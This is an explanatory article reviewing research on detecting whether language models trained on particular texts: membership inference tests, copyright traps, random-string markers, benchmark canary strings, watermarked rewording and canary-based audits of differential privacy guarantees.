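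The same mistake has affected research on other media. *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) reports that published tests on a model that matches images with captions fell to an AUC of about 0.51 once the used and unused items came from the same source. For audio models, *AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that tests adapted from text and video performed close to guessing, and reached 0.60 with a new method. It tested only for recordings used in fine-tuning, which usually leaves a stronger trace than the main training run.

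### The unknown false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no membership test on ordinary text can give convincing evidence about a commercial model. An accuser has to show that the result would be unlikely if the company had not used the text. That requires estimating the test's false-positive rate on the models the company would have produced by training on everything except that text. Those models don't exist, and an outsider without the rest of the data can't estimate how they would behave.

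Measuring the test's false positive rate on other unused texts does not establish the rate for the text in question. For example, half of all models trained without a particular poem might, by chance, assign it a high likelihood, while every other unused text gets a low one. An auditor who tries the test on 1,000 other unused texts would find no false positives, even though the false positive rate for the poem is 50%.

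One reply is to choose comparison texts that are as similar as possible, such as scientific papers from the months just before and just after the model's training data ends. Zhang and colleagues accept that this can remove most of the difference in date. However, it doesn't test whether older work was in the data, and the company may have stopped collecting papers long before the official cutoff, so none of the suspect papers would be in the data. Even a one-month difference can matter. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

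Another approach compares a published work with versions the author could equally well have published. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A company then trains a model on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, with every excerpt from the books removed. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text about Leo Osborne, because the pages it trained on are full of references to Harry Potter. Publishing the book changed the other training data, so the model's result on the unpublished version doesn't show how a model that never trained on the book would treat the published one.

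The objection is strongest for famous works. Few people quote or discuss an obscure technical manual, so publishing it barely changes the rest of the web. But the accuser would need evidence from outside the test that this is true of the work in question.

A court could in principle order a company to provide what an auditor needs to train reference models. But that would include the training data, and searching the data would usually answer the question with less work. Membership tests remain useful to a developer who controls the training and can measure the error rate directly. For outsiders, Zhang and colleagues recommend evidence that does not depend on the missing comparison, including planted random markers and long passages extracted from the model.

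### Testing a whole collection

Maini and colleagues accept that tests on single texts fail, and propose testing a whole collection, a method they call dataset inference. The method combines small differences across many texts. If a text used in training outscores an unused one 55% of the time, a single pair provides almost no evidence. Over 1,000 independent pairs, though, the used texts should win about 550 times. Chance alone would give about 500 wins, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 550 would be hard to dismiss as luck.

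The owner supplies published texts and comparable texts that the company could not have obtained, such as unpublished drafts. The auditor splits both groups in half. On the first halves, the auditor runs 52 membership tests and fits a formula that gives the most weight to the tests that best separate published from unpublished text. The auditor then applies the formula to the second halves and compares the two groups' average scores. This comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had trained on neither group. Maini and colleagues counted a p-value below 0.1 as a detection.

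On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the test correctly detected training on all 20 parts of The Pile using 1,000 texts from each group, with some p-values below 10⁻³⁰. It gave no false positives when comparing two groups of unused texts. False positives should have been rare whenever the two groups matched, because the test combined the p-values from ten random splits into a single value that is below 0.1 only if all ten are.

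Matching groups are hard to find, and adding up small differences magnifies a difference in style as much as a trace of training. If drafts are slightly rougher than finished articles, so that the finished version wins 55% of the time in a model that trained on neither, 1,000 pairs will produce the same tiny p-value, which rules out chance but not this bias.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested the method on both kinds of data. On four parts of The Pile, where the used and unused texts matched, it gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. They then tested it on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers disclose its training data, using questions from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The method correctly detected that the developers had trained on one benchmark's practice questions, but at all three model sizes it also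 flagged two other benchmarks' practice questions that the developers had not used. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, whereas answering "not used" every time would have been right in 15.

Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the false alarms arose because a benchmark's practice and exam questions differ in difficulty or style. The method also failed to detect one set of medical exam questions in any of the medical models that had trained on them.

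They also tested two methods that need no unpublished text. One trains a small language model to imitate the suspect text and uses the imitations for comparison. When the small model was trained on 2,000 documents, a classifier could easily tell its imitations from the originals, and only 12 of 32 answers were correct. With nearly all of the relevant data, the score rose to 23 of 32, but a typical author or benchmark has far too little text for that. The other method checks whether showing the model one text from a collection helps it predict another. If it doesn't, the model may already have learned the collection. On The Pile, this method flagged both the texts used in training and the unused ones. Across all three methods and all the models whose training data were known, 201 of 335 results were correct.

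### When the company rewords the text

The tests above assume that the company trained on the text as published. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, January 2026) examines what happens if the company rewords the text first. In the dispute it describes, a prosecutor has the suspect text and can query the model, the accused company controls the training data, and a judge has to decide without access to that data.

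The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on five collections, including scientific papers and Wikipedia pages, then repeated the process with reworded copies. A language model wrote three rewordings of each prose passage, and software picked the one that best kept the meaning while changing the words. In a further version, the researchers also removed names, numbers and dates. The prosecutor always tested the original text. The table gives averages over the five collections for models fine-tuned with a small set of added parameters.

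| Text used for training | Average AUC of eight tests | AUC of the best test | Used texts the best test caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.88 | 17% |
| Reworded | 0.58 | 0.71 | 6% |
| Reworded, facts removed | 0.53 | 0.60 | 2% |

The best test compared the suspect model with a second model. A control that used only the words in each text had an AUC close to 0.5, which is chance, so differences in date or style probably don't explain these results. When the researchers instead adjusted all of the model's parameters, the tests still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewording.

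Zhang and colleagues were concerned with false accusations, whereas rewording lets a company that did use the text escape detection. Ertan and colleagues argue that the company loses little by rewording, because other language models rated the answers of the model trained on reworded text at 52.8, against 49.5 for the one trained on the originals. But the model scored 47.8 before any fine-tuning, so these ratings are weak evidence of how much it learned from either version. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning. Rewording the trillions of tokens in a main training run would cost much more, and the tests barely work on such runs anyway.

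### When a model reproduces the text

Stronger evidence comes from a model that writes out a long passage of the work. Zhang and colleagues explain why this avoids most of the trouble with false positives. Suppose an auditor tries a number of prompts, and each could plausibly lead to many different continuations. If those continuations are about equally likely for a model that never trained on the work, then

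false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

If each token in a 50-token passage had just two plausible options, there would be about 10¹⁵ ways to write the passage, and an auditor who tried a million prompts would have roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the exact text by luck. Real continuations are not equally likely, so this is only a rough guide. The passage should be long and unpredictable, and the prompt shouldn't contain it, because a model can continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" or repeat a sentence from the prompt without having seen that text in training.

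Even an exact match doesn't identify the copy the company used. A famous paragraph may have reached the model through reviews or quotation sites, and models have reproduced ordinary sequences that researchers had removed from the training data. A match of several thousand words is much harder to explain in these ways.

Researchers have obtained matches that long from commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models released in 2025 and counted blocks of text that matched a book almost word for word. The table shows the longest block each model produced from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

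| Model | Longest near-verbatim block (words) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,070 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6,658 |
| Grok 3 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 821 |

The longest passage is more than a tenth of the book. Short quotations could not plausibly account for it, so the training data almost certainly included most or all of the text in some form. The match doesn't show whether the company bought the book, downloaded a pirated copy or collected it from a website. Percentages can make extraction look smaller than it is. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 4.0% of the book from GPT-4.1, which was about 3,200 words.

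Failure to extract a text is much weaker evidence, because a model can train on a text without being able to recite it. Of the 713 documents that Hayes and colleagues' test correctly identified as training data, the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, even with its first 50 tokens supplied. An author who tried a few hundred prompts would have extracted none of them.

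A strict definition of a match can also hide extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) examined Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the probability of extracting the exact wording was zero under the study's settings, but the probability of extracting a version within five small edits was 82%. The extraction rate for the book was also far higher in the largest model than in the smallest, so failing to extract text from one model is little evidence about another model trained on the same data.

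A little-known novel is also much harder to extract than a famous one, which probably appears in the training data many times. A company can block long quotations in its chat product even if the underlying model can still produce them. The shorter passages of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 therefore don't show that OpenAI used the book less than Google did.

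## How can authors mark text so that training on it can be proved?

Membership tests on ordinary text are unreliable because their false-positive rate is unknown. An author can avoid this problem by marking a text before publishing it. The marker has to be chosen at random so that the author can calculate how often a model that never trained on the text would seem to recognize it. Researchers have tried hidden strings, look-alike letters and reworded sentences as markers, which differ widely in how many copies they need and how easily a company can strip them out.

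### The rank test

Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random sequences of characters, picks one at random, publishes it in an article and keeps the other 999 secret. When a company releases a new model, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 sequences by the log-likelihood the model assigns to each, from most to least likely. If the published sequence is in the top k, the newspaper reports that the model trained on it. The newspaper has to choose k before it sees the log-likelihoods.

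Now suppose that the model never trained on the published sequence. The model's ranking then has no connection with the newspaper's draw. Whatever the ranking looks like, exactly k sequences fill the top k places, and the newspaper was equally likely to have picked any of the 1,000. The chance that it picked one of those k is therefore

false-positive rate = k ÷ 1,000

With k = 10, the rate is 1%. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the model's size, training data or quirks. A model may assign much higher probability to sequences with repeated digits, but the random draw was equally likely to pick any sequence. Ordinary membership tests lack this guarantee because nobody drew the text at random from a list of alternatives.

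Zhang and colleagues, who proved the result in general form, add that the choice of sequence must not affect anything else the model trained on. This rules out markers that other people would repeat, such as a hero's name. They suggest a meaningless string that only a crawler is likely to read, such as one hidden in the code of a web page. Another site may still copy the whole page, including the string, so a positive result shows that the marked text was in the training data, but not that the company took it from the newspaper's own site.

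The company might also suspect that the newspaper ran the test and then claimed to have published whichever sequence ranked highest. To rule this out, the newspaper can deposit the full list and its choice with a third party before publication.

Several articles can provide stronger evidence than one. Suppose ten articles each carry a different sequence with 999 held-out alternatives. If the model trained on none of the articles, each published sequence has a 10% chance of ranking in its top 100, and these chances are independent because the newspaper drew each sequence separately. The chance of five or more ranking there is about one in 600, so together they would be strong evidence even though each alone is weak evidence. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains that exposure expresses the same kind of ranking in bits. First place among 1,000 is about 10 bits, and each additional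 bit halves the false-positive rate.

### How many copies a trap needs

The rank test limits false alarms, but it can detect training only if the marker left a trace in the model. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured how conspicuous a marker has to be. They worked with the team building CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for English and French, and inserted "traps" into 7,500 public-domain books before training. Most traps were passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens that another language model had generated at random. Each book received between one and 1,000 copies of a single trap, and CroissantLLM trained on the books twice during its 3-trillion-token run.

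Two published membership tests could not identify which unmarked books the model had trained on, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. The table shows AUCs for the machine-written traps from a test that divides the model's score by a second model's. Each AUC compares 500 planted traps with 500 held-out ones.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
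| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest traps with the most copies left a clear signal. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of the average book in the study, so they would double the size of a typical book. Even then, an AUC of 0.748 means that a planted trap outscored about three quarters of the held-out ones on average, whereas a rank test at the 1% level requires it to outscore 99%. A publisher with 50 such books could combine the evidence by comparing each planted trap with one held-out trap. The planted trap would be expected to score higher in about 37 of the 50 comparisons. If the model had trained on none of the books, that many would occur only about once in 2,000 times.

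Meeus and colleagues suspected that the model might not be memorizing the traps because they were unrelated to the surrounding text. So in some books they repeated a passage from the book itself. With 50 tokens and 100 copies, the AUC was 0.492, no better than guessing. Making the traps less predictable did help. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least. The AUC was still rising when training ended.

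A website can repeat a nonsense passage 1,000 times without showing it to readers, which a novelist can't do in print. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible element of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler software behind Common Crawl, collected it. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

Repetition also makes a trap easier to remove. Developers routinely delete duplicate documents, which leaves traps in place, but some also delete repeated passages within and across documents. Meeus and colleagues argued in 2024 that deleting repeated passages thoroughly took too many resources on large datasets. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* describes a trap designed to survive this deletion, in which the owner plants slightly different versions of a passage, then tests the model on the original.

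### One secret across many documents

An owner with many documents can put one copy of a marker in each. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added the same random string to the end of every document in a collection. They then compared the tested model's likelihood for that string with its likelihoods for other random strings.

In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more documents strengthened the signal up to about 200 documents. Beyond that, more documents added little, and the length of the string mattered most. A model's average score varies less between long random strings than between short ones, so a long planted string stands out more clearly. When Wei and colleagues increased the amount of other training data while keeping the number of marked documents at 256, the signal weakened in a 70-million-parameter model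 but stayed almost the same in one with 410 million.

To see whether the method would work on a much larger model, the researchers looked for random strings already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, contain many hashes, which are random-looking strings of digits and letters that software computes from a file. Because most of BLOOM's training data are public, the researchers could count how often each hash occurred and compare its score with those of newly generated strings.

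Hashes that occurred more than 90 times reliably stood out from random strings at the 5% significance level. Longer hashes could stand out after far fewer occurrences. One 128-character hash scored about ten standard deviations better than random strings after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100. The number of separate documents matters more than the total number of occurrences. Two of the long hashes occurred many times but scored poorly, and most of their occurrences were repeats within a single document.

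A newspaper or forum could easily put a string on 90 pages, so this result is far more encouraging than the 1,000 copies per book in CroissantLLM. But BLOOM had about 135 times as many parameters and trained on roughly an eighth as many tokens, so neither number can be safely applied to a different model. The 5% level is also lenient for an accusation, since an owner who tested 20 models that had never used the collection would falsely accuse one on average.

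Wei and colleagues also tried a marker that readers can't see. They replaced some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a". Computers treat these as different characters, so a model processes an altered word as several unusual fragments. In the stronger of two versions, they chose which letters to replace at random, separately for each word in the collection. Across 256 documents, this was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters. Unlike random strings, though, look-alikes weakened one another when several owners used them on their own collections. Most words have only a few possible look-alike spellings, and a model trained on enough marked collections will have been trained on nearly all of them.

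Look-alike letters are invisible to people, but they disrupt software that searches or analyzes the text. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) applied them to several benchmarks. On one set of trivia questions, the score of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 68.9 to 44.3, below that of a model it had beaten on the original questions.

Companies can also remove these markers. In *Logit Laundering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) marked 100 paragraphs with random strings or look-alike letters, and simple filters removed every marker. Both kinds of marker are therefore more likely to catch a company that trains on whatever its crawler collects than one that is trying to avoid detection.

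### Markers in the wording itself

Rastogi and colleagues' own method, STAMP, marks text through its choice of words, so a filter has nothing obvious to delete. A language model rewrites each document several times, watermarking each version with a different secret key. For each word, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the probability of the green words. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private.

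The owner later computes the suspect model's perplexity for every version. For each document,

d = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

A model that trained on the public versions should find them more predictable, which makes d negative on average. To judge whether the average could be due to chance, the owner calculates

t = average of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √number of documents)

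For example, if 900 documents have an average d of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, then t is −0.1 ÷ (1 ÷ 30) = −3. Chance alone would produce a value that low about 1 time in 740. Any one of those documents by itself would tell the owner almost nothing.

An owner can't simply publish the original text and compare it with rewritten versions, because language models tend to assign higher probability to text that a language model wrote. On four of five datasets, a program that checked only which words appeared could distinguish originals from rewritten versions with an AUC above 0.8. It could not distinguish versions that carried different keys.

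Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP by training Pythia 1B on a further 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four rewritten benchmarks. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of those tokens. Membership tests on single questions did no better than guessing, but STAMP detected all four benchmarks. The table shows its p-values for these benchmarks and for rewritten versions without a watermark.

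| Benchmark | Rewriting only | Rewriting with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.02 | 0.00012 |
| ARC-C | 0.0051 | 0.00028 |
| MMLU | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| GSM8K | 0.0014 | 0.0000066 |

The watermark probably helps because it makes the wording a little less predictable, and less predictable copyright traps were also easier to detect. A sample of 600 questions was enough for p-values of around 0.001, and keeping more than five private versions added little.

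Rastogi and colleagues drew a single public version for each benchmark as a whole. If a model happened to favor the green words of that version's key, it would favor all the public questions at once, yet the formula for t treats each question as separate evidence. They checked for this by applying the same public keys to questions and other texts that they had kept out of training, and the lowest p-value was 0.07. An owner could guard against the problem by using different keys for each document and drawing the public version separately for each one.

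The researchers also trained the model on 500 rewritten abstracts from a language-technology conference and 44 rewritten posts from a newsletter. The p-values were about 3 in a trillion for the abstracts and 0.0024 for the posts. GPT-4 rated 99% of 1,000 rewritten abstracts as acceptable or better than the original, but authors who reviewed 40 of these rewrites of their own abstracts were less satisfied. They preferred four to the originals and accepted 24 without changes, but wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. Such rewriting may be tolerable for an abstract or a test question, but few novelists or poets would let software rewrite every sentence, even lightly.

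*LexiMark* (2025) describes a lighter approach that replaces only the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms. It reports higher AUCs than earlier techniques. To know the false-positive rate, though, the text's owner would still have to choose among the possible synonyms at random and keep the unused versions for comparison.

Even with better rewriting, these tests would have limits. Rastogi and colleagues tested only continued training of a small finished model. The trace of a single copy could be much fainter in a main training run of trillions of tokens, although larger models memorize more, which may offset some of this. Other people may also quote the public wording, so a model could learn part of it without training on the owner's copy.

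A company could remove a marker in the wording by rewording the text again before training. Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, used simulations, without training any models, to test whether markers such as rare words, invented technical claims and unusual comments in computer code can survive this. Each trial drew 30 scores from a bell curve and, if the simulated model had trained on the markers, shifted the curve by an amount based on earlier papers. The overall AUC across 36,000 trials was 0.892, and it was 0.864 when the company reworded everything. These results show how well the test would work if those shifts were right, but provide no evidence that a real model would retain a reworded marker. An invented technical claim could also mislead readers who take it for fact.

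All of these tests use the model's likelihoods, which many commercial services don't provide. An auditor can detect training on watermarked text without them, because a model that trains on enough of it starts to use the green words slightly more often in its own writing, and anyone with the key can count them. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have detected this when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. That might help a company that suspects a rival of fine-tuning a model on its chatbot's answers, but no author supplies close to 5% of a main training run.

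Hu and colleagues also showed that a developer can defeat such tests by altering a model's outputs. The rank test's guarantee covers only false accusations, so a negative result is weak evidence that the text wasn't used if the company had a reason to hide its training data.

### Random strings that are already in the text

Most text is already online without a marker, but some of it contains random strings that can serve as one. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea behind the BLOOM experiment into a test that needs no preparation before publication. Code archives and forums contain many hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. Each type has a known format, so an auditor can generate any number of unused strings in that format and treat them as held-out canaries.

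Rossi and colleagues took 100 of these identifiers from a suspect collection, generated 127 alternatives for each, and combined several membership tests to rank each real identifier among its alternatives. If the model never trained on the collection, each real identifier is equally likely to take any of the 128 places in its ranking, so the 100 ranks should be evenly spread. If the model did train on it, more real identifiers will rank near the top than chance would predict. The researchers counted a p-value below 0.01 as a detection.

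The test was tried on three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters and on OLMo 7B, all open models whose training data could be checked. It detected every collection the developers had used, including seven separate parts of The Pile, with no p-value above 0.0031. It raised no false alarms in seven comparisons with unused text, but seven is far too few to confirm a 1% false-positive rate. The case for the test therefore depends mainly on whether the identifiers really are random.

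Some collections left much stronger traces than others. On the largest Pythia model, a plain likelihood test had an AUC of 0.72 for identifiers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only 0.50 for those from Stack Exchange. The researchers detected the Stack Exchange trace only when they combined several tests.

The generated alternatives must have exactly the same format as the real identifiers. If a forum writes its hashes in lowercase and the auditor generates uppercase ones, a model may score the two groups differently even if it never trained on the forum. Rossi and colleagues found that mismatches like this caused false positives. An auditor should also leave out any identifier that appears elsewhere. The hash of a popular program may be on hundreds of download pages, and a model could have learned it from any of them.

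Novels and news articles rarely contain such strings. For math problems, Rossi and colleagues made substitutes by changing the numbers and recalculating the answers. After they fine-tuned a small model on 100 problems, the test detected the training with a p-value of about 2 in a million. This version of the test is harder to defend in a real dispute, because people who write math problems tend to choose convenient numbers. A model might score the original higher than a problem with random numbers even if it had trained on neither.

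### The strings in benchmark files

The best-known random marker in AI was originally meant to help developers filter their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for testing language models, came out in 2022 with a long hexadecimal string in its files. If a model trains on test questions, its score no longer shows how well it handles new ones, so the makers of BIG-bench asked developers to search their training data for the string and discard any document that contained it. Nobody can force developers to do this. Other benchmark makers later built their own strings around the BIG-bench string so that the same filter would catch their files too. Writers also add it to online posts that discuss test questions.

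The string can also show that a developer did not filter out every document containing it. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* explains that researchers can check whether a model can reproduce the string. They need only a chat window with web search turned off, not access to the model's likelihoods. Coincidence is not a realistic explanation for a match, because each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, and a model guessing at random would get even the first ten digits right only about once in a trillion attempts.

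*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online post, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that have reproduced the canary string, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has also reproduced it. The post describes Anthropic's case as puzzling, because the company's public statements often strongly imply that it filters for such strings. Google's case is easier to explain because, according to the post, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company doesn't filter for the string and uses other methods to keep benchmarks out of its training data.

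*Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model, says that Google searches for the contents of the tests instead of canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* objects that this misses benchmarks Google didn't think of, as well as posts in which a model works through test problems or experts discuss the answer to one question. A commenter who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini replied that searching for the questions would catch such posts with or without the string, and considered Google's filter stronger.

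The commenter is probably right about pages that copy a known question. But Google can search only for tests it has, while the string can flag a benchmark that nobody at the company has heard of. The commenter and the review's author would both use the two filters together. Even then, the filters could miss a reworded test question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) investigates this problem.

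When a model reproduces the string, its training data almost certainly contained the string, but not necessarily any test questions. A developer could remove every BIG-bench task but leave in a blog post about benchmarks that quotes the string. In the rank test's terms, publishing the marker has affected the rest of the web. As more people copy the string as a request to developers, it becomes weaker evidence of which documents a model trained on.

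The evidence for GPT-4 is more direct. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had been mixed into the model's training data by mistake, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) summarizes a test of GPT-4-base, the model before it was trained as a chatbot. The model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 tasks tested. This is much better evidence about those four tasks than the canary string could provide, but it reveals little about the other 15, and recalling a task's code is not the same as having learned its answers.

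A model that can't reproduce the canary string may still have trained on the benchmark's questions. The developer might have deleted the string and kept the rest of the file, or used a copy that never included it. A benchmark maker who wants evidence of training, as well as a way for developers to filter out the files, could put an additional random string in each file and mention it nowhere else. Publishing watermarked versions of the questions, as Rastogi and colleagues did, would allow a more direct test of whether the model trained on the questions themselves.

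## How do developers use canaries to check a privacy guarantee?

A developer that trains a model on private emails or medical notes needs to know how much the finished model reveals about any one of them. Training with differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this, but a mistake in the proof or the code can make the stated limit false. Researchers plant canaries to check whether the limit holds.

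### What the guarantee promises

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the notes of 10,000 patients and could equally have left one patient out. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires the two datasets to produce any given result with similar probability, so that nobody who studies the model can say with much confidence whether that patient's notes were in the data. Formally, for any set S of possible models,

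probability of S with the patient ≤ e^ε × probability of S without the patient + δ

and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0 the patient's notes make essentially no difference. At ε = 1 they can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 about 3,000 times. The δ term allows for a small chance that the limit fails, often one in 100,000.

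Developers usually get such a guarantee by training with an algorithm called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, software calculates how each batch of examples should change the model's parameters. DP-SGD calculates the change for each example separately, shrinks any change above a fixed size (a step called clipping), adds the changes together and then adds random noise. Clipping limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise hides most of the example's remaining influence. Developers then use a mathematical proof to convert the amount of noise and the number of training steps into a value of ε.

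To audit the guarantee, someone runs a membership test on a canary and takes S to be all the models for which the test answers "used". The probability of S with the canary in the data is then the test's true-positive rate, and the probability without it is the false-positive rate. This gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If a test detects a canary 20% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%, e^ε must be at least about 20, so ε is at least about 3. A developer who had claimed ε = 1 would be wrong, because ε = 1 allows a true-positive rate of at most 2.7% at that false-positive rate.

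The auditor also has to allow for luck. If the two rates came from 100 models trained with the canary and 100 without it, the true rates could plausibly be as close as 12.7% and 5.4%, and the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 0.8. With 10,000 models of each kind, the lower bound would be about 2.8.

The proof gives an upper bound on leakage, which no attack can exceed for any record if the proof is correct. An audit gives a lower bound, because one attack has achieved that much and a better one might achieve more. When an audit finds a lower bound of 1 against a claimed ε of 4, the proof may overestimate what real attackers can do, or the audit may have used a weak attack or too few trials. The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. But if the audit's lower bound is convincingly above the claimed ε, the guarantee is false.

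### An audit that exposed a coding error

A 2022 training method called Backpropagation Clipping had a claimed ε of 0.21 for a model that recognized handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the claim with one canary, a mislabeled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had been trained on the canary whenever its error on that image fell below a cutoff.

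The test correctly flagged 4,922 of the models trained on the canary and wrongly flagged 174 of the others. If ε were 0.21, as claimed, a test with that false-positive rate should have correctly flagged only about 216. After allowing for sampling error, the researchers concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. They trained so many models partly to get a striking figure. About 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, and the work would have taken roughly eight hours on one graphics processor.

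The cause was a mistake in the noise calculation. The code assumed that averaging over a batch reduced each example's influence after clipping, but the averaging came before clipping. The noise was therefore too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes another error that destroys the guarantee altogether, in which a program clips the average of a batch instead of each example.

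A failed attack would have meant much less, because differential privacy covers every possible record. Tramèr and colleagues point out that failing to detect one canary would not have confirmed the guarantee. They had tried 25 images to find a promising canary, then discarded the models from that search and trained new ones so that the search couldn't bias the result.

An audit of finished models can show that something is wrong without showing where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks the program's internal steps. The tool runs the program on two datasets that differ by one record, and forces every noise-adding step in the second run to return the same output as in the first. The rest of the program should then behave identically, so any difference means that private data has leaked into a part that should not depend on it.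 The tool also checks whether the one record changed the input to a noise-adding step by more than the programmer had declared.

Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, even though they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. A developer can run such checks every time the code changes, but they require access to the code, which most outsiders don't have.

### Auditing with one training run

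Training a large language model 1,000 times to audit it is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to get a valid bound from a single run by planting many canaries at once. The auditor tosses a fair coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data, and the developer trains the model once. The auditor then scores every canary, for example by how much training reduced the model's error on it, and guesses that the highest-scoring canaries went in and the lowest-scoring ones stayed out. The auditor may make no guess about the rest.

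Before training, the odds for each coin are even. Under the guarantee, seeing the model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε. Leaving δ aside, the chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

If ε = 1, an auditor who makes one guess about each of 1,000 canaries can expect to be right at most 73.1% of the time, or 731 times. Luck would produce 780 or more correct guesses in fewer than one in 3,000 audits, so 780 correct guesses would refute the claim that ε = 1. They would also show, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least about 1.1.

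The canaries share one model and may affect one another, so it isn't obvious that 1,000 guesses about one model are as good as guesses about 1,000 separately trained ones. Earlier researchers had tested many canaries in one model without proving that this was valid. Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit on the odds holds for each canary even when the auditor knows how the coins for the earlier ones landed. The auditor can therefore calculate the chance of a given number of correct guesses as if every guess were independent and had the highest success rate the guarantee allows.

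The researchers tested the method on an image classifier with 5,000 canaries. The auditor could see every step of training and insert artificial parameter changes as canaries, much more access than an outsider would have. The audit found lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for claimed values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The researchers tried different numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge makes the stated 95% confidence somewhat too high.

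The auditing method accounts for some of the gap between the claimed values and the bounds. Steinke and colleagues worked through an idealized case in which the exact ε was 4.38. With 100,000 coins, the best bound their method could give was about 2.7, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. They attribute the shortfall to their proof, which must also cover contrived algorithms that leak in ways no practical one would.

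Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, got a tighter bound by using the canaries' scores directly instead of reducing each one to a guess. They fitted one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, then calculated ε from the two curves. For an image classifier with a claimed ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the 2023 method and 4.7 for a later refinement. So most of the gap between the 2023 bound and the claimed ε came from the audit, and the proof was not very pessimistic about an attacker who can watch all of training. However, the new bound assumes that the scores follow bell curves, which the 2023 method does not.

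### Building canaries that are easy to detect

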